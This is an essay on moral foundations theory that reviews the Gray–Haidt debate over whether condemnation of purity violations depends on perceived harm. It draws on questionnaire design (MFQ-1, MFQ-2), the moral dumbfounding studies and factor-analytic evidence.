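Purity, the foundation that matters most to the dispute with Gray, had the weakest support. Graham and colleagues presume that it is the youngest foundation and may have evolved with religion in the past one or two hundred thousand years. They point out that children in several distant cultures, without encouragement from adults, play games like "cooties" in which they pass on an imaginary contamination. But these games appear around age seven or eight, when children have already had years to learn about dirt and germs.

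Purity could also meet all five criteria without refuting Gray. Disgust at contamination might be ancient, automatic and universal, yet lead people to condemn an act only by making them see a victim. The five criteria don't test whether people perceive harm in the acts they condemn, and only the additional requirement of distinctness bears on that question.

Haidt's group regards the list as open to revision. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a new foundation or show that an existing one should be merged or dropped. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries received $500 each, for proposing liberty, wastefulness in group efforts, and ownership. Graham and colleagues compare listing the foundations to counting planets, because millions of objects orbit the sun and astronomers have to decide which are important enough to include.

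Other pluralists divide morality differently. Tage Rai and Alan Fiske propose four motives: unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality. Each belongs to a type of relationship, so the same act can be right in one relationship and wrong in another. For example, a restaurant owner may charge you for dinner, but a friend who has invited you home may not. In the theory of morality-as-cooperation, moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation, and the domains include kin altruism, reciprocity and bravery, but not purity. If experiments showed that every judgment about purity was really about harm, Haidt would therefore lose a foundation, while morality-as-cooperation would be unaffected. Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, observe that theorists disagree about the number and nature of the domains but broadly agree that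 they exist. Gray is an exception. Deutchman and Yang's experiment with 535 people gives him some support, since participants generally saw norms about harm as the most internalized, meaning that people follow them for their own sake.

### Scoring purity by hand

Nobody can observe a foundation directly. Graham and colleagues write that researchers can only "read the finished books", that is, measure the morality a person ended up with. When they say someone scored high on purity, they mean that the person's morality relies heavily on virtues and concepts related to purity. A language model has no evolved moral foundations, so its score can only describe the morality it ended up with.

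The most common instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire of 2011 (MFQ-1). Its developers selected its 30 scored items, six for each foundation, from an original 40. Haidt wrote on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that the developers would not endorse any version shorter than 20 items.

The self-scoring form of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has two parts. In the *relevance* part, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). In the *judgment* part, they rate their agreement with statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each part also has an unscored item to catch people who are not paying attention. For example, someone who rates being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading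 the items carefully.

Three items from each part make up the purity score. Here are invented answers from Nora, who is not religious but is easily disgusted, and Paul, who goes to church every week and is hard to disgust.

| Purity item | Part | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Someone violated standards of purity and decency | Relevance | 2 | 2 |
| 11. Someone did something disgusting | Relevance | 4 | 1 |
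| 16. Someone acted in a way God would approve of | Relevance | 0 | 5 |
| 21. People should not do disgusting things, even if no one is harmed | Judgment | 4 | 0 |
| 27. Some acts are wrong because they are unnatural | Judgment | 2 | 0 |
| 32. Chastity is an important and valuable virtue | Judgment | 0 | 4 |
| **Total (out of 30)** | | **12** | **12** |

Both totals are close to 12.6, the form's average for politically moderate Americans. Moderates' averages for the other foundations range from 16.0 for loyalty to 20.5 for fairness. But Nora and Paul agree about very little. Nora's score comes from disgust and Paul's from religion and sexual restraint, so the total doesn't show what they care about or why.

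Item 21 matters most for the dispute with Gray because its full wording includes the phrase "even if no one is harmed". Gray and Haidt disagree about whether people condemn acts they see as harmless, and this wording makes harmlessness part of the question. Anyone who agrees with the item raises their purity score by endorsing Haidt's side of the argument. A person who condemns disgusting acts because they always seem to hurt somebody has no good way to answer.

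Agreement with item 21 is also weak evidence that harmless wrongs exist. The item is about disgusting things people "should not" do, a phrase that also covers bad manners such as slurping soup. It names no particular act, so Nora might picture a specific one and see a victim in it. Paul rejects the statement and gets the same purity score as Nora, so the total doesn't show whether a person believes in harmless wrongs.

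The two parts of MFQ-1 also measure somewhat different things. Relevance ratings show what people believe about their own moral thinking, which can be wrong. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) treats these ratings as abstract assessments and adds judgments of particular statements and scenarios, as well as questions about what people would do for money. The judgment part of MFQ-1 was supposed to be more concrete, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* (2023) argues that its items are general statements too. Praising chastity, for instance, is different from judging somebody's affair. The format also affects the answers. In *Measuring Morality* (2023), Wormley, Scott and colleagues explained the answers of 464,229 people much better when they treated relevance and judgment items as two separate kinds.

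### From MFQ-1 to MFQ-2

By 2023, Haidt's group had several reasons to replace the questionnaire. Atari and colleagues report that its scores were often inconsistent outside Western countries and hard to compare between countries. Some items were also hard to translate. Translators struggled to put the one about "unnatural" acts into Farsi, for example. Some researchers used only the relevance part, which the developers had never intended to be used alone.

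Fairness was also a problem, because the word can mean either that everyone gets the same or that people get what they have earned. Atari and colleagues replaced the fairness foundation with *equality*, which is about equal treatment and outcomes, and *proportionality*, which is about rewards that match merit or contribution. A person can want hard workers to earn more and also want less inequality overall, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

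MFQ-1 mostly failed to measure proportionality, at least in the United States. Among 494 Americans surveyed by Atari and colleagues, its fairness score correlated at 0.47 with being upset about income inequality and at 0.00 with believing that harder-working people should end up with more money. An American with a low fairness score on MFQ-1 might therefore care a great deal about fairness in the sense of people getting what they deserve.

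The split also reversed the group's earlier position. In 2013, Graham and colleagues wrote that they did not believe equality was a separate foundation, because they considered equal shares a special case of shares in proportion to contributions.

Atari and colleagues developed the new questionnaire, MFQ-2, in three studies:

- **Study 1** (3,360 people) was for choosing the items. The team wrote 116 statements and cut them to 90, 71 and then 50 over three rounds of testing, first in the United States and India, then with Iran added, and finally in the United States, Ecuador and China. They dropped items that nearly everyone answered alike, that repeated others or that did not fit with the rest of their foundation.
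- **Study 2** (3,902 people in 19 populations) was for checking whether the remaining items formed six reliable scales that worked across cultures, and for comparing groups. It led to the final 36 items, six per foundation.
- **Study 3** (1,410 people in three populations) was for checking whether the scores agreed with other measures of similar things and predicted more than MFQ-1 did.

Samples from so many countries are an improvement on MFQ-1, which its developers had tested mostly on English-speaking visitors to their own website. Some samples were still small. The team planned to survey 200 Iranians but stopped at 100 because the survey was long and economic sanctions prevented them from paying participants.

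The way the MFQ-2 items were chosen also limits what the questionnaire can show about morality. Statements were written for six foundations decided in advance, and were kept if they held together with the others for the same foundation. This is a sensible way to build a questionnaire for a theory you already accept. If it works, it shows that six concerns can be measured, but not that morality has six parts. Someone who began with Rai and Fiske's four motives could have followed the same steps and produced a questionnaire with four scales.

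In MFQ-2, people rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). It has no relevance part. Because Haidt's theory is about intuitions, the team deliberately wrote many statements about feelings, such as being pained by seeing someone ignore another person's needs. A high score can therefore reflect how strongly people react as well as what they believe. It is unclear what such a statement would describe in a language model.

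The wording also still refers to harmlessness. The first pool of purity statements included being bothered by disgusting acts "even if no one is harmed" and feeling uneasy about an acquaintance's "unusual but harmless sexual fetish". The second statement, which is in the final questionnaire, is an even weaker test of Gray's theory than item 21, because a person can feel uneasy about an acquaintance without thinking he has done anything wrong.

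### Judging acts

Both questionnaires are about the respondent's own concerns and feelings. People can report these accurately and still judge particular acts in ways that don't match them. A manager might call loyalty one of her most important values but see nothing wrong with an employee leaving for a competitor. General statements also leave out details that people fill in for themselves. When asked about respect for authority, one person may think of a police officer and another of a climate scientist.

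The Moral Foundations Vignettes are meant to measure judgments of acts instead. They are 132 very short stories, each about someone violating one of the foundations, which now include liberty. Every story begins with "You see" and is 14 to 17 words long. In one violation of care, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much more attractive than him. People rate how wrong each act is, from "not at all" to "extremely". Control stories about odd but innocent behaviour, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, show whether a person condemns anything unusual.

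The developers tried to keep the foundations separate. Most of their care stories are about strangers, so that loyalty is not involved. In the loyalty stories, someone publicly embarrasses a group that is competing with another. All the purity stories include something physically disgusting, and none is about a sacred object like a flag or a cross, because people may revere these for reasons other than purity. This makes the purity stories more uniform than the questionnaire items but also narrower, and they barely cover Paul's concern about what God approves of.

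Among 416 attentive respondents, MFQ-1 scores were only moderately related to judgments of the stories. For each foundation, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the MFQ-1 scale judged the matching stories between 0.24 and 0.47 standard deviations more harshly, with their other MFQ-1 scores held constant. Liberals scored higher than conservatives on fairness in MFQ-1, but judgments of the fairness stories were unrelated to ideology. The developers suspect that this is because their stories are about cheating and free riding, which people of all political views dislike, rather than about inequality.

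Even judgments of acts may differ from people's first reactions. Graham and colleagues describe experiments that recorded quick responses to words and pictures. Liberals reacted more strongly to loyalty, authority and purity than their stated opinions suggested, while conservatives showed no such gap. Participants who were told to answer MFQ-1 with their gut reactions said these matched their considered opinions, so the liberals were apparently unaware of the difference. Self-reports alone are therefore not enough to support a theory about intuition.

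To check that each story violated the intended foundation, the developers asked about 30 people per story why the act was wrong. Respondents had to choose one main reason from a list that included harm, unfairness, betrayal and impurity, or say that the act was not wrong. A story stayed in the set if at least 60% chose the intended reason and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others.

This check shows that people recognize the themes, but it can't rule out that they also see harm in the purity stories. Someone who saw both impurity and harm in an act could choose only one of them. In one purity story, for example, a person urinates in a public pool. Most respondents could choose impurity as the main reason and still see harm to the other swimmers.

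## Do people condemn acts they see as harmless?

To show that purity matters in its own right, pluralists need acts that people condemn without seeing any harm in them. Their argument goes like this:

1. People see some offensive acts as harmless.
2. They morally condemn some of those acts anyway.
3. If someone perceives no harm in an act, perceived harm can't be what makes them condemn it.
4. Therefore, something other than perceived harm drives some moral condemnation.

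Hardly anyone disputes the argument's logic, but people disagree about whether participants really see such acts as harmless and really condemn them morally. The argument depends on whether the participants see an act as harmless, not on whether the researcher does. Even if people do morally condemn acts they see as harmless, that would not establish Haidt's foundations, since the condemnation could come from respect for rules or a low opinion of the person rather than a sense of purity.

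### Julie and Mark

The most famous test is a story that Haidt and two colleagues used in an unpublished study in 2000. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, are on holiday in France. One night they decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

The researchers interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia and argued against their reasons for condemning the siblings. If a student worried about birth defects, for example, the interviewer mentioned the contraception. The share of students who said the siblings' act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, so only about four people had changed their minds. Haidt later wrote that many people end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but just know it is. He and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*,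 which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgment while being puzzled to find no reasons for it. Stanley (2019) lists similar effects for stories about other taboos, including eating a pet dog.

Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgment and that people look for reasons afterwards. But this assumes the students accepted that nobody would be hurt. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) tested this assumption by asking 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100, without asking whether the siblings had done wrong. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average). They found it much less believable that the relationship would not suffer (25) and that the siblings and those close to them would face no bad consequences (20).

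Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The interviewer told nearly all of the 21 that it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but most withdrew reasons they had given earlier. Fifteen chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they looked dumbfounded. Yet when the researchers asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. When asked about the contradiction, most said they had felt pressure to answer as though harm were impossible.

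Expecting harm was not enough to make students condemn the siblings, though. Of the seven who thought the act was OK, five also couldn't believe that it would have no bad consequences. The seven differed from the others mainly in how they expected the act to affect the siblings' relationship. Only one of them expected the relationship to suffer, compared with 19 of the 21 who condemned the act.

In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for those who had no reason to condemn the siblings, because they believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Fourteen students qualified, and four of them had condemned the act. When interviewed, one of the four withdrew her condemnation, another gave up her principle, and a third said he had only meant that society disapproves, which left one student of the 53 who was truly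 dumbfounded.

This result is evidence against dumbfounding, but it doesn't show that only one student saw a harmless wrong. Someone who says "incest breaks a rule, and that is enough" gives a reason without naming a victim, so they would not be dumbfounded but would still be a counterexample to Gray's theory. Many of the students were open to this view in principle. When asked to choose, 42% said that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed, though most of these students appealed to wider bad consequences when asked why.

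Few of the students seem to have judged Julie and Mark this way. The percentages and correlations that Royzman and colleagues report imply that about 36 students condemned the siblings, and that only about five of these accepted that there would be no bad consequences. One of the five was the woman who gave up her principle but still condemned the siblings. Harmless wrongs were therefore rare but did occur, which is compatible with Gray's position in 2018 but not with the later claim that they do not exist.

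### Five offensive stories

College students are not the best people on whom to test pluralism, because Haidt thinks their morality is unusually focused on harm. His earlier interviews in Philadelphia, Porto Alegre and Recife are more informative. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, told adults five stories that were meant to be offensive but harmless:

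- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it.
- A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week.
- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt and, if so, who and how. The interviewer also asked whether seeing the act would bother the participant, whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether a country where people often did this would have a bad custom. The last question tests whether the participant sees the act as wrong everywhere.

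| Story | Named a victim | Would be bothered | Stop or punish | Wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 20% | 40% | 34% | 35% |
| Promise | 34% | 37% | 20% | 42% |
| Dog | 33% | 72% | 45% | 36% |
| Kissing | 59% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Chicken | 45% | 79% | 64% | 64% |

Gray's group has cited the 59% of adults who named a victim in the kissing story as evidence that people see harm in incest. It is good evidence that the story failed as an example of a harmless act. In that story, 36% of adults said the siblings might be harmed, and 23% named someone else, usually the parents if they found out. But it was the only one of the five stories in which most adults named a victim. Across all five, adults named a victim in 38% of cases, and a victim other than the actor in only 13%.

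To see whether condemnation depended on those victims, Haidt and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which a person said that nobody was hurt but that the act would bother them. On average, adults wanted to stop or punish the actor in 51% of these cases, compared with 45% of all cases. This step also removed cases in which the act didn't bother the person, so the increase doesn't mean that harmlessness made people harsher. But if condemnation required a victim, the figure would probably have been well below half.

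A comparison of two groups in Philadelphia is even harder for Gray to explain. Students at the University of Pennsylvania named a victim in 28% of cases, and poorer adults interviewed outside a nearby McDonald's did so in 34%. Yet the students judged the acts universally wrong in only 14% of cases, while the poorer adults did so in 63%. A six-point difference in perceived harm can't easily account for a 49-point difference in condemnation.

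Gray could reply that a yes-or-no question about harm is too crude. Two people who both name a victim may disagree greatly about how badly the victim suffers, and people who say "nobody" may still feel that something bad could happen. The wording also seems to matter. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 40% of participants said that defiling a dead animal could harm the animal. When asked about the chicken story in 1993, only 8% of adults named any victim other than the man. Each group in the 1993 study also had only 30 adults. These are reasons to repeat the study with better measures of harm, but they don't explain why the two groups in Philadelphia answered the same crude question so similarly and then disagreed so much about what was wrong.

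### Are these moral judgments?

The other factual premise, that people condemn such acts morally, is also open to doubt. Many studies ask whether an act is "wrong", which can mean foolish or improper. Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022) point out another problem in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, this time with scales that run from "not immoral" to "very immoral". People answer a little carelessly, and when they see an act as not immoral, any error on such a scale counts as some immorality. Some participants may also treat the middle of the scale as neutral.

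Kollareth and colleagues instead used a scale that ran from moral to immoral with a marked neutral point. In four studies, American internet users rated acts that earlier researchers had treated as violations of purity, such as eating rotten food or selling one's soul. They typically judged the acts only slightly immoral, if at all. The researchers left out very unusual acts and, in the first study, described the actor as living alone, so that the ratings would not reflect weirdness or harm to others.

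This weakens much of the evidence for harmless wrongs, but not all of it. Selling one's soul may mean little to an American who doesn't believe in souls. But the poorer adults in the 1993 study called an act "wrong" and also said it would be a bad custom in any country. That was a demanding question, since only 72% of adults said the same about a girl who hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing.

People may also be judging the actor more than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were more likely to be dumbfounded when they had to justify condemning a harmless but offensive act than a harmful one. But they were much less likely to be dumbfounded when they had to justify their judgment of the person who did it. Someone might see no victim in the chicken story and still conclude that the man can't be trusted. That would be a moral judgment without a present victim, but it wouldn't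 require a purity foundation. It would fit Gray's theory only if people worry about the man's character because of the harm he might do.

### Which comes first

When people do name a victim, pluralists can say that people condemned the act first and then found the victim. Haidt and colleagues proposed this in 1993. In their model, seeing harm can lead people to condemn an act, condemning it can lead them to see harm, and feelings are a separate source of condemnation. They describe a child who condemned the woman with the flag and then suggested, hesitantly, that the rag might clog the drain. They also cite experiments by Paul Rozin, a psychologist who studies disgust, in which people refused juice that had contained a cockroach even after learning that the cockroach was sterile. If these people had given germs as their reason, it could not have been the whole reason.

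Gray, Schein and Ward (2014), in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, argued that people can perceive victims without slow reasoning. Participants rated the harmfulness and immorality of clearly harmful acts such as murder, clearly harmless acts such as taking a bus, and supposedly harmless wrongs such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. The half who had to answer quickly perceived more harm than the half who had plenty of time. If people had to work out a harm to justify their judgements, those in a hurry should have perceived less.

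Like the response times for murder and gossip, this result counts against slow rationalization, but it doesn't show that people perceive harm before they condemn. Quick condemnation followed by dyadic completion would produce the same result. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of the students they interviewed may have expected Julie and Mark to suffer because the students had already judged them, but see no reason to doubt that the students sincerely believed it.

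Asking about harm before wrongness partly solves the problem. Royzman and colleagues did this in their first study and found that students already doubted the story. But people can silently condemn incest as they read, so they may still judge the act wrong before they think about harm.

Adding harm to an act, as Hester and colleagues did with invented verbs, can't show that harm is the only cause of condemnation. To show that, researchers have to remove the harm, leave the offence in place, and see whether people stop condemning the act. The interviews about Julie and Mark were an attempt at this, but participants still believed the act was harmful, so their condemnation isn't evidence for either theory.

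A better experiment would use an unfamiliar practice, about which people have no fixed beliefs. Researchers could randomly vary whether the practice seems degrading and, separately, whether it hurts anyone. They would also need to check whether participants believed it was harmful, preferably by asking a separate group so that the question did not influence the moral verdicts. If people are convinced that neither version hurts anybody, Gray's theory predicts that the degrading version will seem no more immoral than the ordinary one, while Haidt's predicts that it will seem more immoral, at least in communities that care about purity. If people saw more harm in the degrading version despite what the researchers told them, the experiment could not distinguish between the theories, because perceived harm and degradation would still vary together.

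### Disgust

Many pluralists think disgust drives the condemnation of impurity. In the 1993 study, the seven groups that moralized the acts most included children. In these groups, people's answers about whether an act would bother them matched their judgments about whether it was wrong everywhere 70% of the time. Their answers about harm matched only 56% of the time, little better than chance. Among the college students and the wealthier children in Philadelphia, the answers about harm matched more often, at 66% against 55%. So harm may matter more to some people's moral judgments than to others'.

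In *Harm mediates the disgust-immorality link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray (2016) argued instead that disgusting acts seem immoral only when they also seem harmful. Cleaning up after a sick child is disgusting, for example, but nobody condemns it. Across three studies, people who were more disgusted by an act also condemned it more, but the link shrank, and often vanished, once the researchers accounted for perceived harm.

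Statisticians call this pattern *mediation*. Suppose disgust correlates at 0.5 with perceived harm, and perceived harm correlates at 0.8 with condemnation. If disgust affects condemnation only by making people see harm, then disgust and condemnation should correlate at

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

If researchers find that, people who feel more disgust at an act condemn it no more than others who see the same amount of harm in it.

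The same three correlations would also appear if the chain ran backwards, with condemnation making people see harm and the perceived harm then disgusting them, or if perceived harm caused both the disgust and the condemnation. A mediation analysis can therefore count against a simple model in which disgust acts on condemnation directly, but it can't show which of these other models is true. The result also depends on how well each variable is measured. If the question about disgust measures it poorly, disgust will seem to contribute little even if it matters a lot.

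People use the word "disgusting" for things that outrage them as well as for things that turn their stomachs, so Kollareth and colleagues asked about both disgust and feeling "grossed out". Participants found purity violations that threatened health, such as eating rotten food, grosser but less disgusting than violations such as selling one's soul. They rated harm to other people as more disgusting than the purity violations. A study that asks only about "disgust" may therefore be partly measuring moral disapproval.

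Experiments that create disgust avoid some of these problems. Pratt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that combines the results of many such experiments. Across them, exposing people to something disgusting but unrelated, such as a bad smell, did not make them condemn acts more harshly. This is strong evidence against the claim that any feeling of disgust leads to condemnation. It is weaker evidence about disgust at the act itself, since people may recognize that a smell has nothing to do with what they are judging.

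Pratt and colleagues ran five studies, with 2,055 participants in total, on when people treat health as a moral matter. They first developed a questionnaire about three kinds of harm from poor health: to oneself, to other people and to society. In a survey of 700 American adults, the belief that poor health harms other people strongly predicted moralization. With the other measures held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this belief scored half a standard deviation higher on moralizing health. How easily people felt disgust did not predict moralization.

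A survey can't establish a cause, and the measures of harm and moralization were rather similar. One harm item says that unhealthy people "tend to act harmfully toward other people in general", which is already a criticism of their conduct. The experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how much a health behaviour harmed other people. Participants moralized the behaviour more when it was more harmful, while disgust had no unique effect.

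So harm to others can turn a health issue into a moral one, as Gray's theory predicted. But health is an easy test for the theory, because almost everyone agrees that illness is bad for people and few of the behaviours in question break a religious taboo. Showing that people moralize smoking because of passive smoke doesn't explain why they object to someone cutting up a flag at home.

### About nine meanings of purity

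If purity is a cause of moral judgment, researchers should be able to say what it is. Gray and colleagues reviewed the psychological literature on moral purity from 1990 to 2019. Only three articles used the term in their titles or abstracts in the 15 years before 2005, compared with 215 in the next 15 years. They counted about nine understandings of purity, ranging from respecting God to not eating gross things. Researchers had applied the term to selling one's soul and pouring urine over oneself, but also to keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing clothes that don't match.

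Gray and colleagues argue that the common feature of these acts is that none obviously harms another person. On their account, purity became a label for whatever was left once researchers had set such harm aside. A category defined by what it excludes can contain unrelated things, so a person's judgment of one act in it may not predict their judgment of another.

Gray and colleagues review four separate claims about purity. They find strong evidence that purity is important in moral rhetoric, ambiguous evidence that concern for it varies between cultures, little evidence that it is a single coherent concept, and no good evidence that it has its own mental mechanism.

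These authors are parties to the dispute, but Kollareth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about coherence from their experiments. A defender of Haidt can reply that his theory predicts variety, because flags and scriptures may now also trigger a foundation that evolved to deal with disease. That reply requires some evidence that the varied acts have a common psychological effect. The usual candidates are disgust and a sense that the act taints the soul, but participants gave higher ratings on both to acts that harmed other people, so neither is specific to purity.

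None of this shows that people condemn impurity because of harm. An incoherent category can contain several real moral concerns with different causes. Kollareth and colleagues mention that morality may consist of a very large number of overlapping rules with no common feature. If so, Haidt's list of foundations is too short and Gray's single template is wrong. In Royzman and colleagues' small test of the flag story, seven of 26 students (27%) called the woman's behaviour morally wrong, and they mentioned the nation's history and symbols. Those students might have been concerned about respect rather than purity or harm.

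### Can broad harm be refuted?

Gray's theory can account for many apparent counterexamples because it counts damage to souls, nations and social order as harm. An SPSP article defending moral foundations theory accuses Gray's group of a bait-and-switch between a strong claim about harm and a weak one that covers almost any damage to a person, group, institution or spirit. The complaint is fair whenever evidence for one claim is used to support the other. If people condemn blasphemy because they think it angers God, that supports a very broad theory of harm, but not the idea that concern for other people's suffering explains all of morality.

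A broad theory can still be refutable. People who worry about souls often have in mind a definite victim and a definite harm. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, members of Gray's group describe an email from a Southern Baptist preacher, who thanked them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they saw it as harmful. It would count against the theory if a congregation turned out not to have such a belief, or lost it without changing its moral views.

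The theory becomes irrefutable if researchers look for harm only after they know the verdict, because with enough imagination they can find a victim for any condemned act. The same is true if they count any rating above the bottom of a scale as perceived harm, since careless answers alone would then make every act appear harmful. Kollareth and colleagues identified this problem in ratings of immorality. Pluralists can also protect their theory from refutation by claiming that every victim a participant names is an afterthought.

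A fair test would therefore fix the list of possible victims in advance, including souls, gods and society, and ask how badly each would suffer. The 1993 interviews came closer to this than their critics usually acknowledge. The interviewers recorded any victim people mentioned, including a dead mother's spirit, the country and the flag. Adults still named no victim in 62% of cases, and many of them condemned the acts. This is evidence against even the broad version of Gray's theory, unless people had victims in mind that they didn't mention.

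Pratt and colleagues' survey also found that neither harm to oneself nor harm to society predicted how much people moralized health, once harm to other people was accounted for. The three measures were correlated, so the survey may understate what harm to oneself and harm to society contribute. Still, the result is a difficulty for Gray, who often relies on these two harms to explain why people condemn private acts. If they do little to make people moralize smoking or overeating, it is less plausible that they are enough to make people moralize a meal eaten alone.

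The most direct evidence would come from people whose beliefs about victims change, such as Brahmins who stop believing that the son's meal can hurt his father's soul. Researchers would have to follow them for years and also ask whether they think the meal harms the family or the community. Anyone who no longer saw any victim but still condemned the son as strongly as before, without effort, would be a counterexample to Gray's theory, even on its broadest definition of harm.

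## Can the moral foundations be told apart?

People can mean three things when they call two moral concerns distinct, and fears can illustrate each one. Some people are afraid of dogs and others of heights, so in a questionnaire about fears the dog items would correlate with one another, and so would the height items. The two fears would then be *separate factors in answers*. They could still come from a single fear mechanism in the brain, in which case they would not be *separate mental processes*. Finally, they could have *separate power to predict*. Knowing how much someone fears heights helps you predict whether they will refuse to stand on a balcony, even if you already know how much they fear dogs.

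Gray's theory rules out separate processes for care and purity but allows separate statistical factors. People who think that sin damages the soul aren't necessarily the people who worry about battery hens, so their answers could form two clusters even if everyone condemns only what they see as harmful. Separate processes could also produce closely correlated answers, just as the lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly even though the legs are separate. Evidence about answers therefore can't settle a dispute about processes, although both sides have used it that way.

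### Correlations between foundations

Critics of moral foundations theory cite two very high correlations from MFQ-1: 0.88 between loyalty and authority, and 0.80 between purity and authority. Whether these are too high depends on what kind of correlation they are. Random error in two scales weakens the correlation between their scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

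The 0.88 is almost certainly a correlation between *latent factors*, the underlying dimensions that factor analysis estimates after allowing for error, and the 0.80 presumably is too. When Atari and colleagues gave MFQ-1 to 840 Americans and Indians, Cronbach's alpha was 0.79 for loyalty and 0.78 for authority. Scores this noisy would correlate at only about 0.78 even if loyalty and authority were the same thing.

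The correlation of 0.88 between the loyalty and authority factors should be compared with 1. Comparing it with a reliability of 0.78 could wrongly suggest that loyalty scores resemble authority scores more than they resemble themselves. Squaring 0.88 gives 0.77, so the two factors share about 77% of their variance. That leaves a little room for people who are loyal but not deferential.

Both correlations are between binding foundations. They are a reason to consider merging loyalty, authority and purity into one broad concern for group and tradition, but they have no bearing on whether purity is really about harm.

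In their SPSP article, Schein and Gray cite a correlation of 0.87 between harm and purity and argue that measurement specialists would doubt that two such closely related things are distinct. But the figure comes from ratings of acts that vary widely in severity. People will rate murder higher than a white lie on almost any negative scale, so part of the correlation probably reflects how bad the acts are overall.

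Questionnaire scores compare people instead of acts and give a very different result. Blankenship, Craig and Machacek (2021), in *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning*, gave 153 people recruited online reworded versions of the judgment items in MFQ-1. They combined care and fairness into one score and the three binding foundations into another. The two scores had almost no correlation (0.003).

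Both results can be true. If people tend to see the same acts as impure and as harmful, their ratings of impurity and harm will correlate across acts, but someone who cares a lot about purity need not care a lot about suffering.

### Five factors fit badly

Factor analysts judge a model by how well it reproduces the correlations between items. One common measure, the comparative fit index (CFI), is 0 for a model that does no better than assuming all items are unrelated, and 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

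MFQ-1's five-factor model falls well short on the CFI. Zakharin and Bates report a CFI of only 0.824 in the questionnaire's original data from 34,476 people. The model passed another test, the root mean square error of approximation, which favors simpler models. In later studies of the full questionnaire, the CFI was often even lower, including 0.679 among Swedish students and 0.681 among South Korean students. The CFI was higher, about 0.94, in studies that used only the relevance items, which fits the earlier evidence that the two question formats measure somewhat different things.

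The five-factor model fitted poorly, but in most of these studies it fitted better than models with fewer factors, so its poor fit is not evidence for a single factor. Some researchers preferred two factors; in Britain, for instance, one team thought "compassion" and "traditionalism" described the answers better. None of these results shows that concern about purity is a form of concern about harm.

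Zakharin and Bates built a better model using answers from 2,039 British adults. They started from a model that allowed for the two question formats, added one component at a time using half the sample, and then checked the result on the other half.

| Components of the model | CFI |
|---|---|
| Five foundations and two question formats | 0.843 |
| Plus broad concerns for individuals and for groups | 0.901 |
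| Plus two more foundations | 0.918 |
| Plus a left–right tilt | 0.950 |
| Plus a general tendency to give high ratings | 0.963 |

The two extra foundations come from dividing loyalty and purity. Loyalty splits into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community. Purity splits into "sanctity", which covers God's approval, chastity and the different roles of men and women, and a narrower purity factor about disgusting, indecent and unnatural acts.

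This division would distinguish Nora from Paul, whose invented answers gave them the same purity score of 12 out of 30. On the four items that remain in the purity factor, Nora gets 12 out of 20 and Paul gets 3. On the other two, about God's approval and chastity, Nora gets 0 out of 10 and Paul gets 9.

But the extra foundations improved the fit only slightly, accounting for 0.017 of the total rise of 0.120, although their share might have been different if Zakharin and Bates had added the components in another order. Broad tendencies contributed more, including a person's left or right leaning and a habit of rating everything highly. A person's answer to an item about chastity therefore reflects several things besides any concern specific to purity.

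The final model is also very flexible. It uses 232 adjustable values to reproduce 495 averages, variances and covariances, whereas the plain five-factor model uses 100. Zakharin and Bates guarded against fitting noise by testing the model in the second half of their sample, where the CFI was 0.956, and in four other datasets. However, they re-estimated the values each time, so the model's flexibility improved its fit in those tests too. The fit was worst among 452 Chinese students, with a CFI of 0.932.

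### When the same item works differently

Even a model that fits well in one country may not fit in another, in which case researchers can't compare scores between the two. Atari and colleagues cite a study that tested the 20-item short form of MFQ-1 in 27 countries and found that it lacked the measurement invariance needed for such comparisons. The researchers began with nine countries, and in every one the five-factor model produced at least one correlation between factors above 1, which is impossible. This often happens when a model has more factors than the answers support.

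The short form has only four items per foundation, and the respondents, mostly students, all answered them in the same order. But the full questionnaire also failed when Atari and two colleagues compared it in Iran and the United States. The five-factor structure did not hold across the two countries, and the items differed in their baselines and in how strongly they tracked the factors. How distinct the foundations look depends partly on the country. In the American answers, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, while in the Iranian answers all five were closely connected.

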